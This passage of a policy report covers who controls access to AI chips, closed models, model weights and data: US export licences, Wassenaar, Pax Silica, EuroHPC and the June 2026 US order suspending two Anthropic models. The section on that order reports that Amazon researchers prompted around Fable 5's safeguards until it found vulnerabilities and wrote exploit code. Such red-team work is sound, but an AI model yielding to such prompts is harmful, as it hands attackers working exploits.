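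The record so far best fits the label reading. China made the pledges itself, many of them involve regional groups that include non-members, and none came from a decision by WAICO's Council. But the organisation has had little time to do anything else. Its main recorded step after the July ceremony was to gain eight more signatories, and SESEC described its leadership and governance as still unsettled in early August. New organisations often begin with their founder's existing projects. The label reading would be much less convincing if the Council paid for something China had not already offered, or if another member supplied it.

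## Who decides which countries get advanced chips and shared computing capacity?

China can offer WAICO's members training and open models, but it has few advanced chips to spare. Most countries that want chips buy ones designed by American companies and made in Taiwan, and the US government decides which buyers need its permission. It can do this without a vote in any international body, and it rewrote its rules three times in 2026. Governments can also pool money for shared computing centres. The European Union does so on a large scale, but it still has to buy the chips from the same suppliers.

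### How a chip licence works

An exporter applies for a licence to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. Whether the exporter needs one depends first on the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The exporter then checks where the chip is going, where the buyer's ultimate parent company is based and whether an exception applies.

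Officials review export license applications with a presumption of approval, with a presumption of denial, or case by case. In January 2026 BIS moved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, according to its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The chip must have a TPP below 21,000, and an independent American laboratory must test each shipment. The exporter must also show that American customers won't have to wait longer, and its shipments to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. Faster chips still face a presumption of denial.

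American rules also apply to chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for goods that a foreign factory makes with American technology or software. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the rule still applies worldwide to advanced computing chips. A chip shipped directly from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need a US licence. Taiwan could also restrict its own exports, and the Dutch government could stop ASML from supplying the machines that make the chips. Any one of these three governments can hold up a buyer's supply.

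A licence gives officials much less control after the chips are delivered. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls assume somebody can check how a buyer uses its chips and notice if the chips move to a third country. The controls provide no technical means of doing either.

### From country tiers to separate deals

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to set worldwide terms for buying advanced chips with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy fairly freely, and countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost nothing. Each country in between had a standard cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, though countries and companies that accepted security conditions could get more. The rule divided the EU's single market by putting ten members in the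 top tier and the other seventeen in the middle one.

Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the obligations were due to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It promised a replacement but took eighteen months to produce one. In the meantime BIS enforced licence requirements for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere whose parent was based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. Wise (2026), a trade lawyer, reports that BIS had to issue guidance in May 2026 to confirm that the requirement for these companies, which dated from 2023, still applied.

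The administration also made deals with individual governments. It agreed an AI framework with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, and that November it authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips.

In July 2026 the United States gave the United Arab Emirates much better terms for buying advanced chips. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) lets Emirati government agencies receive them without a licence, although state-owned companies don't automatically qualify. Listed American companies operating there have the same right, as do G42 and its subsidiary Core42, according to *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (The Straits Times). The two Emirati companies must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their status.

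BIS justified the change by citing the Emirates' help against Iran, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, and export controls that American officials monitor on site. Few countries could offer as much. The rule also promised favourable treatment for MGX, a state-backed investment firm. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded that the commerce secretary testify about security risks. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) notes that MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to President Trump's family. The payment doesn't establish why BIS changed the rule, but it shows a weakness of separate deals, since other countries can't tell what they would have to do to get the same terms.

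The framework and the July rule together count as coordination, although no international body took part.

### The rules since November 2026

BIS announced the long-promised replacement in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the agency relied on a 2018 law that allows it to skip prior public notice and comment.

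The new rule extends the licence requirement to chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will end up elsewhere. It also covers rented computing capacity. A supplier needs a licence for any data centre in the world that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100 chips at 15,800 TPP each) to companies based in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. If a data centre's operator won't disclose enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knew. Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

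| Buyer | Licence needed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Most countries, such as France or Ethiopia | Generally no | The buyer's parent must not be based in a restricted country |
| Locally owned company in the five added countries | Yes | American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports the sale |
| Emirati government and approved companies | No | BIS keeps a list of approved companies |
| Other buyers in the Emirates | Yes | Presumption of approval |
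| Buyer in China | Yes | Case by case for H200-class chips, presumption of denial for faster ones |
| Large data centre serving Chinese companies, anywhere | Yes | Case by case |

Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries where every covered shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies. Most of the UN's 193 members therefore face no licence requirement based on destination. Ethiopia's health ministry could buy its eight chips without US approval, so its main obstacles are money, staff and finding a seller.

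Some of the governments that have asked most publicly for access are in a much worse position. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists two of them as arms-embargoed countries: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which appealed for access at the Security Council, and Cambodia, which appealed at WAICO's launch. A hospital in either country would face a presumption of denial if it tried to buy even a few of these chips.

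In the five added countries, the exemption for American companies affects the kind of access people can get. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, who expects new projects to be delayed by months. He thinks telecoms firms, research institutes and national AI projects will suffer because they want to own their chips. Customers renting from American cloud companies will notice less. A Malaysian ministry can therefore still get computing time, but an American company is more likely to control the machines.

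The affected governments responded separately, even though four of the five belong to ASEAN and its leaders were meeting in Manila that week. Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using the country to get round other states' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help American officials with checks. According to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2025 statistics but used only 1% of the chips, because most went straight to other countries. On 17 November, a Singaporean minister and the head of BIS agreed to work out practical arrangements for continued access. Malaysia's trade minister told data centre operators to comply.

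Benvenisti and Downs would expect this when weaker states face a strong one separately. But Singapore may also have done better alone, since it has detailed records of the chips in its data centres and may be able to offer checks that its neighbours can't match.

China can also make it risky for companies to comply with American rules. In *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, Okun and Viterale recall that China warned companies in May 2025 that carrying out American restrictions on Huawei's chips might break Chinese law. If China issued a similar warning about the new American rules, a data centre in Johor could face American penalties for keeping its Chinese customers and Chinese penalties for dropping them. The American rules may also tighten again, because four chip security bills await a vote in Congress.

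### How Wassenaar's members got round a veto

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an international forum for export controls with 42 member states. It covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Members agree on a common list of items to control, but each government puts the list into its own law and decides which exports to license.

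Wassenaar decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision by formally objecting. A member can keep an item off the list this way but cannot stop another member's sale. In CoCom, the Western body that Wassenaar replaced, a single government could also object to another's sale of listed goods to the Soviet bloc.

Russia is a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, but China is not. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, other members complained that it was blocking most important additions to the common export control list. Meetings are confidential, so outsiders can't check exactly who objected to what, but the list visibly failed to keep up with new types of chipmaking equipment and quantum computers in commercial development.

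Several members then adopted the blocked controls at home, often in nearly the same words. Spain did so in 2023, followed in 2024 by Britain, France, Canada and others. In September 2024 the United States added its own version, which gave other countries a reason to match it. Exporters could send the newly controlled items without a licence to countries with equivalent controls, but for other countries they had to apply for one and could be refused. A year later the European Commission added many of the same items to the EU's common list.

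In Tsebelis's terms, these governments removed a veto player, Russia, whose position was far from theirs. They could do without Russia because it makes little of the equipment in question. This is coordination by the strict definition, since it changed the terms on which buyers can get chipmaking tools. It also supports Keohane and Victor's view that a willing group can make progress while a wider body is stuck.

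The Wassenaar case is weaker evidence about sharing chips, because suppliers can withhold goods without buyers' help. The blocked updates also did not cause all the controls outside Wassenaar. The American controls on AI chips that began in October 2022 were aimed at China, and Wassenaar's founding terms bar it from being directed against any state or group of states, so the United States would probably have acted on its own even if Russia had never blocked anything. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their controls on chipmaking machines in 2023 after direct talks with Washington.

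Membership of the stalled Wassenaar Arrangement still has some value, because BIS uses a list of its members, minus Malta, Russia and Ukraine, in its own rules. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a chip designer can now qualify as "authorized", which makes it easier to have chips manufactured, only if it is headquartered in a listed country, in a second group of favoured countries or in Taiwan. The United Arab Emirates joined the second group in July through a bilateral deal and, according to The Straits Times, is its only member outside the multilateral export-control regimes.

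### Does joining Pax Silica bring chips?

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a supply-chain coalition. Seven countries signed the coalition's founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel (ITIF, 2026). Qatar and the Emirates joined next (Hudson Institute, 2026). India signed on the last day of the New Delhi AI summit, more quickly than expected, according to Bhandari (2026). Nine more parties joined in June (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026), and by August there were 25 signatories.

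Members promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chip production and AI infrastructure, and to depend less on suppliers they don't trust. They also promise to help each other enforce their policies for protecting sensitive technology. On 15 November 2026 ten of them signed a further declaration in San Francisco, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). The declaration refers to "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies" and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chain cooperation and one on security. The passages on access don't specify a quantity of chips or a right to a licence.

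The experience of five countries does not suggest that joining Pax Silica brings access to advanced chips. Singapore and Israel were founding members. Within a day of Singapore's signing in San Francisco, BIS announced that exports of advanced chips to Singapore would need a licence, and the same rule left Israel's chip designers unable to qualify as "authorized". The Emirates and Qatar joined at about the same time, but only the Emirates got licence-free access, and BIS did not mention Pax Silica among its reasons. India was already outside the group of countries that needed licences.

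Pax Silica may bring factories to the Philippines, which plans a hub of about 1,600 hectares to process minerals and make components for chips and AI hardware. Head Topics' *Philippines says Pax Silica deal not to be signed at ASEAN Summit* (2026) reports that the hub will contain no data centres. It adds that the two governments, which had reportedly aimed to sign the deal in November, now hope to sign it by the end of 2026. The Philippines would gain industry and a place in the supply chain, but the country's researchers would not get computing time from the hub.

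In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) call Pax Silica a timely restart of the global discussion because they think the UN is too slow and gives non-democratic states too much weight. Both work for Israel's National Digital Agency. Their argument is stronger for securing supplies among countries that already trade chips than for deciding who else gets them. Even some important suppliers have limited influence in such a club. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has ASML, but that its lack of a common chip policy weakens its bargaining position.

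### Sharing computers instead

Countries that can't change the American rules can still share what they can buy. The EU's scheme, EuroHPC, is by far the most developed. Set up in 2018, it brings together the EU, more than 30 European states and private partners to buy supercomputers and place them in member countries.

The payment rule also settles much of the argument over who gets to use the machines. The EU pays up to about half the cost of a machine and receives a matching share of its computing time, which EuroHPC awards to researchers and companies through open calls. The host country, or a group of countries that paid together, allocates the rest. Finland hosts the LUMI supercomputer on these terms, and its partner countries receive time in proportion to their contributions. Start-ups and small companies can get free time through "AI factories", support centres attached to the supercomputers.

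The largest machine is JUPITER, in the German town of Jülich. It cost about €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from German public funds. EuroHPC chose the site in 2022, and the machine opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. Together, the chips provide about 0.14% of Stanford HAI's world total. A GB300 is more than twice as fast as an H100, so the American authorisation for G42 alone covered around three times JUPITER's computing power.

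In February 2025 the European Commission proposed much larger centres, AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. It first planned up to five, backed by €20 billion, and by June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest from 16 member states. The formal competition slipped from 2025 into 2026, partly because governments first had to change EuroHPC's legal rules. No gigafactory was running by late 2026. Under the new rules, the EU pays at most 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, participating states at least match that, and private investors pay most of the rest. Much of the capacity will therefore go to paying customers.

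Other regions have much less shared computing capacity. In Latin America, more than 30 institutions worked on Latam-GPT, a regional language model led by a Chilean research centre, with about $550,000, mostly from a regional development bank. They trained the first version mainly on Amazon's cloud. Africa's largest plan for a regional network is commercial. ASEAN members have national supercomputers and some research cooperation, but no jointly owned AI machine like JUPITER.

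| Scheme | Who pays | Who decides on users | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | EuroHPC and Germany, half each | Each allocates its own share | About 24,000 chips | Three years from choice of site to opening |
| EU gigafactories | EU, member states, mostly private investors | Operators, with a public share | None yet, about 100,000 chips per site planned | Competition slipped into 2026 |
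| Latam-GPT | Regional development bank and Chilean research centre | Project team | Cloud capacity, no shared machine of its own | First version in February 2026 |
| Cassava, an African technology company | The company and its investors | The company, through sales | About 12,000 chips planned in five countries | Three to four years from 2025 |

Europe's advantage is partly money, but EuroHPC's design also helps it avoid Scharpf's joint-decision trap, in which governments that must all agree get stuck with old arrangements, and the long hold-outs Fearon expects when countries bargain over lasting terms. Each EuroHPC machine has a separate agreement and is out of date within several years, so a country that dislikes its share can put its money into a different machine next time. African or Latin American governments could use separate agreements for each machine without copying the rest of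 the EU. They would still need a common budget, which the EU already had when EuroHPC was set up.

A grant of shared computing time would suit only part of the health ministry's work. The ministry could use a public supercomputer to fine-tune an Amharic model, because that project has an end date. Answering nurses' questions every day requires capacity that is always available, which research machines seldom offer.

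The location of a shared centre also matters under the American rules. If Latin American governments built a jointly owned centre in Brazil, its chips would need a licence. In Chile they generally would not, unless the centre provided more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing to companies from restricted countries, such as Cuba and Nicaragua.

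## Who decides which countries can use closed models or hold model weights?

A country that can't get enough chips can still pay for access to an American company's models. But in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to cut off all foreigners from its two newest models. Anthropic switched both off worldwide, and the order stayed in force for 18 days. Governments that wanted access had to ask Anthropic or the US government, because no international body had power over either.

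### Who could test Mythos in April

In early April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company did not put it on general sale, but let chosen organisations use it through Project Glasswing to find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers could exploit them. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that twelve American technology companies formed the core group and 40 other organisations also got access.

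Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also tried out the preview. Most European agencies could not. Politico spoke to officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model either.

The Decoder attributes the difference mainly to expertise. AISI had more than 100 technical staff and could pay above usual government rates, while the EU's AI Office had struggled to fill posts. But AISI had no legal right to the model either, so its access depended on Anthropic's goodwill.

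The International Network of AI Safety Institutes might have divided the testing among its members, since they already work on common test methods. But it can't make a developer give a tester access, and a member that has access can't simply pass it on to the others.

The EU's AI Act was not much help because it mainly covers models that a developer places on the EU market, and Mythos Preview was not on the market. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, told Politico that this was why the EU had been sidelined. For models the Act does cover, the European Commission can demand documents, test the model and, if necessary, order the developer to restrict or withdraw it, though these powers were not due to start until August 2026.

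Under EU guidelines, a model that a developer uses only internally still counts as being on the market if that use is essential to a product or service in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. If Anthropic relied on Mythos to run a service it sold to Europeans, for example, regulators might have been able to argue that the model was on the market. That could eventually have let the AI Office test it. It would not have given European agencies a right to use Mythos to check their own systems, because the AI Act doesn't require developers to supply their models to anyone.

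### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only Glasswing partners could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, Fable identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The administration believed Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

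Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter on 12 June that it needed a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter from a copy that Bloomberg saw. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

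Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's other models kept working. A health ministry that had built its nurses' tool on Fable 5 could have switched to an older Claude model. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American firms Dragos and Cisco, also kept access to Mythos Preview.

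This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The tool was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. Just Security notes that the department had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that the Anthropic order had no interagency review and didn't need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

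The US government didn't have to consult its own agencies, let alone other countries. The Wassenaar Arrangement couldn't have overruled it, because members decide for themselves which exports to license. A WTO case would probably have run into the national security exception, and would have taken far longer than 18 days.

### What Britain and the EU wanted

Accounts conflict over whether Britain asked for an exemption. Prime Minister Keir Starmer asked for a "carve-out" for British nationals and companies, according to a New York Post article reproduced in part in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). An American official told the Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to President Trump told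 The Telegraph there was "zero chance". But Starmer's spokesman told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026).

The American accounts all come from anonymous sources. Britain probably lobbied that weekend to get access back, and Washington was unwilling to give it special treatment. It is unclear whether Starmer personally made a formal request.

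According to Cybersecurity Italia's *G7*, the stated reason for refusing was that the United States was working with Anthropic to make the models safe for all users worldwide. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that officials expected any rollback to apply globally. This reasoning makes sense if the problem was a weakness in the model, but it is then hard to see why the order exempted Americans, who could exploit the same weakness.

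The G7 was the best-placed international body because its leaders were meeting in Évian, France, that week. Diplomats told Reuters that several delegations discussed wider access with Lutnick at a dinner on 15 June. The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* describes a plan to let selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the models. The G7 couldn't adopt such a plan without the United States because only the Commerce Department could issue the licences. Britain's membership of Pax Silica didn't exempt it either.

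The EU was negotiating directly with Anthropic, which in late May had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. The two sides still had to agree on terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). Constantin says the June order cut ENISA off, but Bloomberg's later account, in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), suggests that the order interrupted the talks. ENISA therefore seems to have lost an offer of access, and had probably never used the model.

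### How access came back

Lutnick partly reversed the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the phrase "certain trusted partners" for these organisations. Diplomats in Évian had used a similar phrase, but the partners on this list were American. South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reports that there were more than 100 of them. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The same day, OpenAI said it was limiting its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

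On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) the company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5, even though Anthropic no longer needed a licence. The company said it was coordinating with the US government on extending access to them. The UN's Global Dialogue, which opened in Geneva on 6 July, had no authority over either.

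ENISA had Mythos 5 by 10 September, about 100 days after the Commission confirmed the offer. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days, so they can't explain most of the delay. Bargaining over the type and scope of access caused some of it, and the informal coordination with Washington may have caused some of the rest. ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had released on 1 September.

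AISI didn't get Mythos 5.1 either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. AISI's director told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for the restriction but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*.

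Firmer evidence of American involvement emerged later that month. The White House's cyber office asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their next models with AISI until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior US official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a few weeks earlier, which would fit that policy only if US authorities had tested it first.

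The safety institutes' network could have drawn up a testing schedule, since both the American and the British institute belong to it. But the network has no authority over the White House, which had made the request. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration withdrew the request in October. AISI then tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November.

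The American decisions were unilateral, and ENISA's access came from a deal with a company, so none of these changes was coordination in the strict sense. Britain regained early testing, but it has no agreement that would stop Washington from making the same request again.

### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The June order had an uncertain legal basis. American export rules cover sending technology abroad and "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology, such as source code, to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable user sends questions and receives answers but never sees the model's code or weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model.

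The government could reply that enough answers can reveal much of the technology. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. But the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the finished, machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. By analogy, the possibility of distillation wouldn't make ordinary use a release. On 23 June, one company sued the government over the order. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), several members of Congress also questioned what they called a significant new use of export controls.

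The law is clearer for model weights. Anyone who receives them has the working model itself, so giving them to a foreigner is probably a release of technology. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have created a permanent control category for weights. Without that category, the Commerce Department could still send a developer another letter.

A foreign government that has an American developer's consent to hold closed weights may also need the US government's. Researchers have proposed giving states with good enough security tiered access to weights, but the reported offers to Britain and the EU covered only using and testing the models.

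### Open weights as a fallback

A government that can't rely on access to closed models can download an open-weight one. The best of these are Chinese, but still some months behind the leading closed models. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). With a gap of that size, a country relying on Chinese open models would have roughly what users of closed models had six months earlier.

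How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A six-month-old model may be good enough to answer nurses' questions in Amharic, if it works well in that language. A cybersecurity agency is worse off with an older model, because attackers may already be using a newer one.

Running a large open model also takes a fair amount of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so the model needs eight chips. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts that to four, usually with some loss of quality. Eight chips may be enough for a ministry, but a whole country's hospitals and businesses would need many more. A government that rents those chips from an American cloud company still depends on the United States, though it can move its copy of the model to another supplier.

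Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because the weights were on machines it controlled. No developer can switch off an open-weight model for people who have already downloaded it.

Governments had a similar problem with encryption in the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption software but it spread around the world anyway. Solicitors Journal (2026) points out that closed AI models are easier to control, because developers supply them as a service and running them usually takes a data centre. It says this is unlikely to last if open models keep catching up and need less hardware. Hostile states, which are among the main threats, may already have enough hardware.

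### China's draft controls

China could also restrict this fallback. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

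| | US order of June 2026 | EU AI Act | China's draft of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | Access by a foreign national | Placing a model on the EU market | Export of a listed technology |
| Use through a website or app | Needed a licence | Covered if the developer offers it in the EU | Not covered |
| Weights already published | Not affected | Covered, with lighter duties for some models | Exempt |
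| Duty to supply foreigners | None | None | None |

The American order stopped foreigners from using two models through a service, whereas the Chinese draft would not restrict that kind of use but would control the transfer of the technology.

A ministry that has already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it. Access to future models is less certain, because the draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, and officials can refuse even a simplified licence. Joining WAICO doesn't protect a country from such a refusal, since the agreement doesn't oblige China to publish any weights.

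### Do these restrictions improve security?

The case for restricting the most capable models rests on their hacking ability. Mythos Preview found thousands of software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting them. American officials feared that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia would use such models. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's most advanced cyber test in 5 hours and 18 minutes for about $50. The institute had expected to use the test for several months, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. If open models are about six months behind closed ones, holding back a closed model gives defenders roughly that long to fix their systems.

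This is a good argument for releasing Mythos in stages, as Anthropic did in April, but a much weaker one for the June order. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But more than 40 cybersecurity experts, led by Facebook's former security chief Alex Stamos, also wrote to the government to warn that the ban would hurt defenders more than attackers.

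Excluding AISI also meant losing tests that help British agencies decide what to warn companies about and that can reveal dangers American testers have missed. Testing models in the United States first, then giving them to allies before release, would protect American interests without keeping allies out for long.

Critics also argue that such orders push allies towards other suppliers. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said countries would be at fault if they didn't "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg Government's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Britain had recently launched a fund for domestic AI companies, and the European Commission had just proposed a law to reduce reliance on foreign cloud and AI suppliers. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, said the order undercut the government's programme to promote American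 AI abroad, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

These reactions are evidence of worry, but they don't establish that allies have switched. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese open models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. He also thought that no other country was close enough to the United States in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider.

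## Why is there no common agreement on sharing data?

Data is as easy to copy as model weights, so a government can't control it by watching a few factories and shipments. Governments rely instead on laws about who may collect, copy and send data, and several countries' laws can apply to the same file. The most ambitious attempt at common rules is the Agreement on Electronic Commerce, which some WTO members negotiated. They finished a text in 2024, but only after dropping the rules on moving data across borders. In March 2026, 66 members decided to bring the agreement into force among themselves because other members were keeping it out of WTO law.

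### Several laws for one file

A company that sells cars can't easily avoid a country's rules, because customs officers can stop the cars at the border. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold explain in *AI regulation* that avoiding rules is much easier when a product can be copied at almost no cost and delivered over the internet. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where it could rely on a "fair use" defence, and then let Europeans search the scans. European copyright law didn't apply to the scanning because no copying took place in Europe. An AI developer can similarly train a model in a country with permissive copyright rules, such as Japan.

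Governments often extend their laws beyond their borders. After a court ruled that Microsoft didn't have to give emails stored in Europe to the FBI, Congress passed the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires American companies to hand over data under a warrant wherever they store it. EU privacy law also continues to protect Europeans' data after it leaves the EU. One file can therefore fall under the laws of the countries where it was collected, where it is stored and where the storage company is based.

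Each kind of law also involves different international bodies. The OECD has had privacy guidelines since 1980, the World Intellectual Property Organization and the WTO both deal with copyright, and developing countries raise the distribution of benefits at the UN. Governments mostly keep security decisions for themselves. Since April 2025, for example, American rules have banned or restricted many deals that would give Chinese companies health data on more than 10,000 Americans, even with names removed.

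For *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) asked nineteen senior practitioners what was changing in the field. The practitioners described rules fragmenting across institutions and countries, and governments treating data more as a strategic asset. They also said that some institutions and communities that opened their data for research or public benefit may now restrict access, because they see AI companies absorb it and give little back. Nineteen people are too few to show how common this is, but such restrictions would reduce the supply of the one kind of data that developers can use without asking permission.

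### What the WTO agreement leaves out

The e-commerce negotiations grew out of a statement by 71 WTO members in 2017, and participation later rose to 91. The United States had been one of the main supporters of rules to keep data moving freely, but in October 2023 it withdrew its proposals on data, saying it needed room to regulate technology companies at home. According to *Electronic Commerce and the World Trade Organization* (Jose and Kaukab, 2025), this led the negotiators to remove the data provisions altogether, including those on data flows, source code and data localisation (requiring companies to keep data inside the country). The parties may return to these topics in later talks.

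The full text, attached to the WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026), still has four provisions that affect data:

- Parties may not charge each other customs duties on electronic transmissions, including their content.
- Each party must have a law protecting personal data, but can design it as it likes.
- A government that chooses to publish data must try to make it machine-readable and free of undue limits on commercial reuse.
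- A party may restrict transfers abroad to protect privacy, as long as its law provides some way of making them.

The third provision could help AI developers a little, though it doesn't require governments to publish anything. The fourth is an exception to a rule that has been removed, so no article now requires a party to let data leave. The ban on duties would count as coordination, since it limits what governments can charge for data from abroad, but the talks deadlocked over whether the data may cross the border at all.

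The WTO's consensus rule can't explain this gap. The participants dropped the data provisions while they were still negotiating among themselves, more than a year before they asked the whole membership to approve anything.

### Why some members object

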